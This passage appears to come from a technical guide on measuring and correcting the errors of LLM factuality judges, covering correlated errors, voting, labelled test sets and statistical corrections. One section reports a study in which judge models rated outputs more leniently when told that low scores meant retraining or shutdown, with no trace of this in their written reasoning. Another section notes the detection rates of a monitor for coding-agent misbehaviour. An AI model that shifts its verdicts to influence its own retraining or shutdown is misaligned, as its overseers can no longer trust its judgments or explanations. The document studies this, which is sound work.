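A different model is a better judge only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

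Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but it still affects how a judge scores other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the rest. The judge gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Giving the judge a good source may therefore help more than using a different model as the judge.

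Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two judges both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two example judges, the result is 4% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 8% if ρ is 0.25, and 20% if they always fail together (ρ = 1).

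Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open models on claims from five datasets. By default, the models accepted claims too readily, and on average 30.2% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. After the researchers raised the threshold for accepting a claim, this fell to 13.3%, compared with the 9.3% that independent errors would have produced. The correlation between errors was about 0.25. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers suggest that the correlation may be higher when one model judges text that the other wrote.

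Pairing judges from different model families, rather than the same family, only reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. The correlation between the judges was 0.26 for different families and 0.36 for the same family. These figures come from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and may differ for written verdicts. About half of the share that both accepted came from the judges' individual error rates, which changing the family does not improve. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a weaker one from a different family.

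Developers can find some shared errors without human labels by giving both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted something false. After the threshold correction, this check found 30% to 78% of the models' shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

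### Majority votes and the ensemble theorem

Suppose that three example judges vote on each claim and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, a false claim passes when exactly two judges accept it or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

False acceptance falls from 20% to 10.4%, and by the same calculation false rejection falls from 5% to 0.7%. But if all three judges fail on the same claims, the rates stay at 20% and 5%, even though the developer has paid for three judges.

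Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that with enough independent votes, errors can become as rare as a developer wants. Their theorem covers tasks with a fixed input, a fixed prompt and a definite correct answer, such as finding the sixth word of a sentence. The generator answers several times, and a judge checks each answer. The same judge then votes K more times on each answer it accepted, and the system picks at random from the answers that win a majority. If the judge accepts a share q of wrong answers, and q is below one half, the share Q that a majority accepts is limited by

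Q ≤ e^(−2K(1/2 − q)²)

For q = 0.2, this limit falls below one in a million at 77 votes. The probability that the chosen answer is wrong is then

(1 − p)qQ / (psS + (1 − p)qQ)

where p is the probability that the generator answers correctly, s is the judge's sensitivity, and S is the share of correct answers that a majority accepts. With the example judge, three extra votes and a generator that is right half the time, the chosen answer is wrong 2.2% of the time. A single check by the same judge would leave 17.4% of accepted answers wrong. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the extra votes approve everything that passed the first check and the figure returns to 17.4%.

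The proof assumes that the votes are independent. Rautenberg and Schippkus argue that sending each query in a fresh context window, with no earlier text, achieves this. A fresh window stops one verdict from influencing the next, but every call still uses the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. The theorem also uses a single q for all wrong answers, although some are much more convincing than others. Consider a judge that always accepts the most plausible fifth of wrong answers and always rejects the rest. Its average q is 0.2, but it would still accept that fifth after a thousand votes. Voting can even make an error more likely. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine votes accepts it 73% of the time.

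The paper's experiments could not reveal this problem because no language model acted as the judge. Qwen3-4B generated the answers, and a program produced each vote by flipping the correct verdict with a probability of 0.25, independently of the other votes. The results matched the theorem because the program's errors met the theorem's main assumption. The theorem also requires a fixed rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, but many of the claims that factuality judges check, such as those in summaries of news articles, have no such rule.

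### What real panels gain

Real judges' votes are far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times and took the majority verdict on which of two answers was better. On one dataset, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions of accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on that dataset and 9.3 on another.

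A different statistical model, in which each item has its own probability of fooling the judge, cut these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Applying that model to the example judge gives these rates of false acceptance:

| Correlation between errors | Three votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from one vote to nine removes only a fifth of the false acceptances. That is about the level Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to checking groundedness. Kohli treated the most common label among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between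 two judges' errors was 0.391, which Kohli converts into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The best model also beat a vote of 15 in the Colombian law study, by 90.5% to 84.3%. A panel can still protect against picking a weak judge, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best.

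Using judges from different companies helped Kohli's panel very little. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

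A panel can also be less safe than the average correlation between its judges' errors suggests. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on 2.1%. Voting can't correct an error that every model makes, so a panel can't reject a false claim that all its judges accept. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar gap between actual and predicted failures on coding tasks.

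In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A split vote is also a good reason to look more closely at a claim. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and when at least one dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Unanimity is still much weaker evidence than it seems, since nine independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

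### Repeatable verdicts

Developers often run a judge several times on the same items to see whether its verdicts change. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show why a judge with consistent verdicts may still judge poorly. They collected about 541,000 judgments in which 21 models chose the better of two answers. Sixteen of the models judged the same pairs three to five times, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.

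Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. But when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct labels, it was right 64.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but was right 96.4% of the time.

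A factuality judge that sees one claim at a time cannot favour the first of two answers, but it can consistently lean towards yes or no. Repeated runs can expose an unreliable judge, because if its verdict on a claim changes, at least one verdict is wrong. They cannot show that a stable judge is accurate, since a judge that accepts every claim gives the same verdicts on every run and has a J of 0.

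### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask a judge how confident it is in each verdict. A confidence score is easiest to use if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. There is little direct evidence on whether factuality judges are calibrated. Norman and colleagues did not measure calibration, because their method needed the probabilities that a model assigns to its output words, which most providers did not make available.

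Ding ran a small test on answers, not verdicts, using GPT-4.1-mini and 50 GPQA questions, and could extract a stated confidence for 39 of them. For those 39, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether the answer was correct. The margin of error ran from −0.10 to 0.49, so there may have been no relationship. On average, confidence and accuracy differed by 32 percentage points.

The probability that the model assigned to its own answer being true is close to a self-judge's verdict. It did no better, with a correlation of 0.19 and a gap of 39 points. Agreement between repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31 and a gap of 30 points. The test had too few questions to show which signal is best, but none was accurate enough to treat as the probability that an answer is correct.

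Developers who run an open model can instead estimate confidence from its internal activations. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on these activations and used them to rank claims that two models had both accepted, from least to most confident. When one false claim was compared with one true claim, the false one ranked first up to 77% of the time (chance is 50%) on the kinds of data used to train the probes. On new datasets, their detection methods reached only 64% to 66%, so a confidence threshold that works for one kind of claim may not work for another.

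## Testing the judge on labelled claims before use

A judge can give stable verdicts, state high confidence and agree with other judges, and still be wrong. To find out how often it is wrong, a developer has to run it on claims whose truth people have already established. The result of this offline test applies to claims like those in the test and to the model and prompt tested, so most of the work goes into choosing and labelling the claims.

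### Building the test set

The developer starts by defining an error precisely enough that two people would label the same claim alike. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a worked example for a customer-support chatbot, recommends replacing broad ideas such as truthfulness with concrete criteria, and checking each sentence as well as the whole reply. The example's test data show how difficult it is to define an error precisely. OpenAI gave GPT-4o two sample conversations to imitate, then had it write the company's policies, the test conversations and their labels. In the sample labelled "accurate", the assistant offers a full refund because the customer ordered a shirt within the last 30 days. The company's policy allows such a refund, but the customer never said when they placed the order. Labellers need a rule that settles whether a reply like this contains an error.

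The claims should come from the intended use, ideally from a random sample of the generator's replies to real questions. Public datasets are often tidier. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and removed about 42% of them because a language model, shown only the statement, considered it ambiguous or impossible to verify. One such statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" is. Removing these examples makes it easier to compare models, but a judge in a live system will have to give verdicts on claims like these, so its test should include them.

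At least two people who know the subject should label each claim independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. A fluent explanation from the judge could change a labeller's conclusion. If the labels differ, a third person can review the evidence. Some claims will stay disputed because the wording or the source supports two readings. The developer can group these separately and report results with and without them, since forcing a yes-or-no label would make part of the judge's score arbitrary.

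Before tuning the judge's prompt, the developer should divide the claims into a tuning set and a test set. Developers normally read the judge's mistakes on the tuning set and rewrite the prompt to fix them, which makes the score on those claims too high. The test set therefore has to stay unseen until the prompt, the model and any threshold are final. Worked examples in the prompt count as tuning too. Seo and colleagues wrote nine, which improved 11 of the 12 general models they tested. These examples should not come from the test set, because they would give the judge some of the answers. Claims from the same document belong in the same set, because otherwise the developer may tune the prompt on near-copies of the test claims.

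### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The developer should report sensitivity and specificity separately. NVIDIA's test results for the fact-checking step in its toolkit, given in *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, show why. The results date from November 2023, except for Gemini's, which are from March 2024, and all of the models are now obsolete.

| Model | True answers accepted | False answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
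|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92% | 69% | 80.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 81.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76% | 89% | 82.5% |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 92% | 93% | 92.5% |

In NVIDIA's test, the overall accuracies of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-003 differ by one point, but the two models would behave very differently in a chatbot. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are false. At the error rates from that test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would let through 31 false answers and withhold 72 correct ones, for an overall accuracy of 89.7%. The other model, text-davinci-003, would let through only 7 false answers but withhold 270 correct ones, for an overall accuracy of 72.3%. The two accuracies were nearly equal in NVIDIA's test because half of its answers were false.

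A balanced test measures both rates efficiently, since a random sample from a good generator contains few false answers. But NVIDIA created its false answers artificially. It took 100 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions, each with a correct answer and a passage of evidence, and wrote an incorrect answer to each. The specificity figures may therefore not apply to a real chatbot's mistakes. The sample was also small, so a measured specificity of 93% on the 100 false answers is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

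Developers can run the same test on their own data with a command in NVIDIA's toolkit. By default, the command uses 50 samples and creates synthetic false answers, so developers who want to test on real mistakes have to collect and label them first.

### When people and the judge disagree

A test counts every mismatch between verdict and label as the judge's error, but sometimes the label is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example from a check of the company's grader, a model with web access that looked for factual errors in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". This gave the company confidence in using the grader to report that GPT-5 had lower hallucination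 rates than earlier models.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the number of claims or the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If people considered a quarter of the claims false, a grader that accepted everything would also have agreed with them 75% of the time. People also assessed only the claims the grader extracted, so the check could not reveal errors in statements the grader overlooked.

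Seo and colleagues tested in more detail whether a judge is right when it disagrees with a human label. They ran four language models on 1,749 labelled examples, and at least one model disagreed with the label on about 40% of them, or roughly 700. Three other AI judges then assessed the models' reasoning in these disputes. People examined the 344 disputes where all three approved the reasoning, and the researchers kept the original label in the rest. The label was wrong in 117 of the 344 (34%), the model was wrong in 68 (20%), and the example was ambiguous in 159 (46%). One ambiguous news summary counted as supported only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" and "United" both meant Manchester United.

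Among the disputes with a clear answer, the model was right more often than the label. But the researchers had already set aside about half of the original disputes because the model's reasoning looked faulty. If the labels in those cases were correct, only about one in six of the original disputes came from a labelling error. The people who examined the 344 disputes read the model's reasoning, which may have influenced them, and at first they agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time.

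Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the judges, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second to fifth among nine judges, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other larger models that it had originally beaten. The corrections also affect Godbole and Jia's findings, because 11 of the 14 datasets came from LLM-AggreFact, the collection they used. In one set of news summaries, the number of examples labelled "unsupported" fell from 47 to 21. Some of the false acceptances that Godbole and Jia counted may therefore have been correct verdicts. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate labels with little ambiguity, and suggest looking for doubtful labels where a strong metric disagrees with them.

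### Errors that people miss

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) examined disagreements in medicine. They collected chatbot replies to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and divided the replies into short sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors. GPT-5, acting as the judge, separately looked for errors in the same replies.

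This produced 834 sections for review. In 402, the human annotators disagreed with each other, and in 389, only GPT-5 had reported an error. Most of the remaining 43 contained errors that the researchers had tried to plant through misleading questions and that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported. Medical experts then judged all 834 sections, as did professional fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence.

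| GPT-5's verdict | Sections | Medical experts found an error | Fact-checkers found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 592 | 530 (90%) | 514 (87%) |
| No error | 242 | 173 (71%) | 115 (48%) |

When GPT-5 reported an error, the reviewers usually agreed, which is consistent with what OpenAI found. But when GPT-5 reported no error in one of these sections, the medical experts disagreed 71% of the time. A developer who settled every dispute in the judge's favour would correct many bad labels but would also hide the errors the judge missed.

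The choice of reference labels greatly changed how good GPT-5 appeared to be. Cecil and Freedman first used only the sections on which all annotators agreed. The annotators had unanimously found errors in just six sections, so only 2% of the errors that GPT-5 reported counted as real. When Cecil and Freedman added the reviewers' verdicts to the labels, the figure rose to 90%. The share of all errors that GPT-5 found, which we call its specificity, was 71% according to the medical experts' labels and 80% according to the fact-checkers'. An individual annotator found only about 20%.

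These results probably overstate GPT-5's performance. Its reports helped determine which sections the reviewers saw, and an error that nobody had reported usually kept the label "correct". When the researchers ran GPT-5 again without having reviewers check its new reports, it scored lower on both measures. The reviewers also read comments from GPT-5 and the annotators, and some experts found an error only after reading them. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections that both had judged, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%.

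Part of the difference also arose because some reviewers counted missing information and bad citations as errors, though the original annotators had not been asked to look for them. A developer can reduce these problems by giving everyone the same definition of an error, hiding which comments came from the judge, and having reviewers also check a random sample of undisputed claims.

People are also more likely to miss errors when they rate a whole reply at once. Most replies with at least three sections that received the top accuracy rating had an error in at least one section. Users' overall impressions are therefore a poor substitute for labels on individual claims.

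### What newer system cards disclose

OpenAI's newer system cards contain less information about its factuality grader. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report hallucination results on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither card's section on hallucinations reports the grader's agreement with people or its error rates. The 75% agreement from 2025 can't replace these missing figures, because it came from a different mix of conversations.

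For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checks whether the model repeats the specific error that a user flagged. Looking for one particular error is probably easier for a grader than searching a whole reply for any mistake, but the check depends on users having flagged real errors.

Preparing test data can also create false rejections. The GPT-5.5 card reports more "fabricated facts" in the model's replies to a set of typical prompts, but OpenAI suspects that some were false positives caused by the process that removes identifying details from conversations. This may be because a reply can look invented once the details it relied on are gone.

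OpenAI does publish detection rates for a different classifier, which looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. It caught 97.6% of cases in a set of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious, and 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. The 97.6% figure comes from running the classifier ten times on each transcript. That gives 210 verdicts but only 21 cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the classifier would miss a new serious case.

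### How many claims a test needs

Showing that a judge rarely accepts false claims takes a surprisingly large test. Suppose the judge rejects all n false claims in the test set. If its true rate of false acceptance is p, the probability of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

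If a judge rejects all 300 false claims in a test, the 95% upper limit on its rate of accepting false claims is about 1%. A judge that accepts one false claim in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300. If the judge accepts one of the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if it accepts three, the limit is about 2.6%.

The developer also has to find the false claims. If 5% of the generator's answers are false, a random sample needs about 6,000 answers to contain 300 false ones, and people have to label all 6,000 because nobody knows in advance which are false.

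| False claims in the test, none accepted | Upper limit on false acceptance | Random answers to label at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for each disputed example. At that speed, one person would take 400 hours to label 6,000 answers. Giving each answer two independent labels, as recommended above, would take 800 hours.

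To measure false acceptance, a developer has to label rejected answers and a random sample of accepted ones, then weight the results by the size of each group. Labelling only the rejected answers would be much less work, but it would find none of the false answers that the judge accepts. Given 6,000 answers, 5% of them false, the example judge rejects 525, including 240 false ones, and accepts 5,475, including the 60 false ones that the developer would miss.

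Measuring a higher error rate takes fewer claims. With 300 false claims, a developer can estimate the example judge's specificity of 0.80 to within about 4.5 percentage points. All these calculations assume the claims are independent. Ten claims that repeat the same mistake from one document provide little more evidence than a single claim. The labels can also help correct a score that the judge gives a generator, as the next section explains.

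### Tests that alter the input

A developer can get false claims more easily by inserting errors into correct answers. Because the developer knows what changed, they also know how the verdict should change. They can also make harmless changes, such as a new layout, to check that the verdict stays the same.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a 2025 project from the French research institute EURECOM, Gatti Pinheiro used this method to test judges that score factual accuracy. A program took 100 questions with correct answers and wrote five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and the other four contained more and more factual errors, with 80% of the facts wrong in the last. A good judge should give each version a lower score than the one before.

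Six models that rated factuality directly had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 with the amount of error, where 1 means the score always falls as errors increase. Systems that split the answer into claims and checked each claim against a reference reached 0.94 to 0.96. Most of these results came from different models, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.86 as a direct judge and 0.94 when it split answers into claims for a separate checker. The gain may therefore come from splitting answers into claims, but it could also come from the checker or the reference text.

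A high correlation does not guarantee good yes/no verdicts. A judge could rank all five versions correctly and still score four of them above the acceptance threshold. Gatti Pinheiro also notes that some alterations changed the wording but not the meaning, and a judge would be right not to lower its score for those.

The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, runs a wider range of tests (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, *Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026). It uses a language model to rewrite answers so that the correct verdict reverses, and to make changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or altering the length. It also repeats identical inputs to see whether the verdict changes. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on marking essays and judging the safety of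 AI replies, but not on judging factuality.

No judge did well on every test. On a set of replies to dangerous requests, the judges averaged 83% for consistency on identical inputs but only 50% on answers rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. However, most tests used only ten original items. With ten items, a single judge's score of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

The rewritten inputs also need checking. For a separate test on records of AI agents at work, Dev and colleagues had a model insert rule violations into 16 records, and people had to edit 14 of them. An unchecked test could penalise a judge for missing an error that the rewriting model never inserted.

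Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) argue that a fixed list of alterations cannot suit every judge. Formatting, for example, should not affect a groundedness verdict but can be relevant to a rating of how professional a text looks. Their system, SANE, gives an AI agent the judge's instructions, its code and sample inputs. The agent works out what the judge should be able to detect, designs suitable alterations and writes the test cases. SANE then uses a panel of three GPT-5.2 verdicts to check that each alteration suits the judge's task, that the new text contains it, and that the expected effect on the score is right. About 57% of SANE's potential test cases passed all these checks, compared with 61% for the Judge Reliability Harness.

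Ludwick and Hsiao then checked whether judges that do well on these tests also agree with people. They ranked 11 models by how often they passed the groundedness tests, and again by how well their scores separated good from bad summaries in FaithBench, the human-labelled dataset of difficult summaries. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the Judge Reliability Harness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Most models scored similarly high on the Harness tests, even though their FaithBench results varied widely.

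This is good evidence that well-chosen alterations can help a developer shortlist judges before paying for labels. It is less clear how far the result extends, because it covers 11 models, one human-labelled dataset and one type of judge. People did not check the generated cases, and the comparison used 165 cases from SANE but only 55 from the Harness. A pass rate on altered inputs doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity on real claims, so the developer still needs a labelled sample from the intended use.

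### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

A judge's verdict on the same claim can also change with the surrounding prompt. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three open models to rate 1,520 AI replies as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the test with three versions of a short warning added to the prompt: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

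All three warnings made the judges more lenient on average. Across two safety datasets, the share of replies they rated unsafe fell by about 3 percentage points. The largest fall in those datasets was for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which rated 33.1% of subtly harmful replies unsafe without a warning and 23.3% after the warning about release to millions of users. The researchers had expected this warning to make judges stricter, because it described a reward for high scores instead of a penalty for low ones.

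On a third dataset, which contained general questions, all three judges instead became more likely to rate refusals to answer as unsafe. Some of the leniency on the safety datasets was an improvement, because the judges wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words related to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. A keyword search can miss indirect references, but the result suggests that a developer could read the judge's explanations and see no sign of the effect.

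The study did not test factuality or the leading commercial models, so the size of any effect on a factuality judge is unknown. The risk is easy to avoid in an offline test, though. If the live prompt includes a sentence saying that a rejection will block a reply or affect the generator's training, the test prompt should include it too. The developer can also run the test set with and without the sentence, and remove the sentence if the verdicts change.

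## Correcting a factuality score for the judge's errors

Developers usually report a generator's factuality as the share of its answers that the judge accepts. This share is a biased estimate of the generator's accuracy because it includes false answers that the judge accepted and leaves out true ones that it rejected. Judging more answers does not remove the bias, but a developer who has tested the judge on labelled claims can use the test results to correct the score.

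### How the judge's errors change a score

The judge accepts a share of the true answers equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the false answers equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

accepted share = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

which simplifies to

accepted share = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

The example judge has a J of 0.75 and accepts 20% of false answers, so it produces these scores:

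| True accuracy | Accepted share |
|---|---|
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 94.25% |

The score is correct at 80% because the two kinds of error cancel. Out of 100 answers, the judge wrongly accepts 4 of the 20 false ones and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 true ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that every imperfect judge has such a crossing point, at (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The score is too high for generators whose true accuracy is below this point and too low for those above it.

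A judge's errors can partly cancel out, making it look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, the judge made 24 errors. Eight were in one direction and 16 in the other, so they changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. The errors would not have offset each other to the same extent if the generator's accuracy had been different.

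The distortion matters most for very accurate generators. With the example judge, a generator that is wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong 5.75% of the time. If a new version halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, the judge's rejection rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, so a 50% reduction in errors looks like a 12% reduction.

The measured gap between two generators shrinks as well. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by J, so a real gap of 5 points becomes 3.75. The better generator still scores higher, but the smaller gap is easier to mistake for chance.

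An ordinary confidence interval does not account for the judge's errors. If the example judge accepts 87.5% of 10,000 answers, the usual 95% interval runs from 86.9% to 88.1% and excludes the true figure of 90%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The usual intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy.

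### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the same equation for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the example judge accepts 87.5% of answers, the formula gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.90, the true accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula only works if the judge does better than chance. When J is 0, the judge accepts the same share of answers however accurate the generator is, so no correction can recover the generator's accuracy.

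Developers only have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected score needs an interval that allows for errors in both. Lee and colleagues start from this standard error:

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J

Here a is the share of the n judged answers that the judge accepted, and θ is the corrected accuracy. The judge's sensitivity, se, is measured on m₁ true claims, and its specificity, sp, on m₀ false claims. The 95% interval is θ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

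Suppose the example judge accepts 87.5% of a very large set of answers, and the developer measured its error rates on 100 true and 100 false claims. The first term is close to zero because the set of answers is so large. The false claims contribute 0.1² × 0.16/100 = 0.000016, and the true claims contribute 0.9² × 0.0475/100 = 0.000385. The standard error is √0.000401 / 0.75 = 0.027, so the corrected accuracy is 90%, plus or minus 5.2 points.

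Lee and colleagues then adjust for small samples by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labelled claims, making a similar change to the judged answers, and shifting the centre of the interval slightly. The adjusted interval here runs from about 85.5% to 97.0%. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

Judging more answers barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. The unadjusted margin is 5.9 points with 1,000 judged answers and 5.2 with a very large number. The uncertainty grows quickly as J falls, because the formula divides by J.

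The correction can also give impossible results. If the example judge accepted 96% of a generator's answers, the corrected accuracy would be 101%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled items that were missing from one catalogue, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar pairs of review comments, set negative results to zero. This keeps the score in range, but a result far outside 0% to 100% is a sign that the error rates are wrong or are based on too few labels.

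### How to divide the labels between true and false claims

In the worked case, the true claims account for 96% of the variance in the corrected score, because most of the generator's answers are true and any error in the sensitivity affects all of them. The developer would therefore do better with more true claims and fewer false ones. For judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, Lee and colleagues give this approximate rule:

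false claims / true claims ≈ (1/accepted share − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For the example judge, the ratio of false to true claims is (1/0.875 − 1) × √(0.20/0.05) = 0.29. Out of 200 labelled claims, about 156 should be true and 44 false, which narrows the margin from 5.2 points to 4.4. If the judge accepted only 30% of the answers, the ratio would be 4.7, or about 165 false claims and 35 true ones. The developer doesn't yet know the error rates, so Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, for example ten claims of each kind.

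The rule helps only if the developer can choose how many claims of each kind to include. People would have to label about 1,000 random answers to find 100 false ones from a generator that is right 90% of the time. With those 1,000 labels, they could estimate the generator's accuracy to within 1.9 points without a judge. The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore makes most sense when suitable labelled claims already exist or when the developer can reuse them for many scores.

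Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels on randomly chosen answers. For the example judge, their large-sample condition holds when the true accuracy is between 32.5% and 87.5%. A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often needs a J of at least 0.71 to have any advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark.

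### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the generator's answers, and the judge gives verdicts on both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

true accuracy ≈ accepted share in the large set − (accepted share in the sample − share of the sample that people labelled true)

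The part in brackets measures how far the judge's score is from the human score. Suppose people label 200 random answers and find 180 true and 20 false, for a score of 90%. The example judge accepts 171 of the true answers and 4 of the false ones. That is 87.5% of the sample, 2.5 points below the human score. The developer adds those 2.5 points to the share of answers the judge accepts in the large set.

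A later version called PPI++ lets the developer decide how much weight to give the judge:

true accuracy ≈ share of the sample that people labelled true + λ × (accepted share in the large set − accepted share in the sample)

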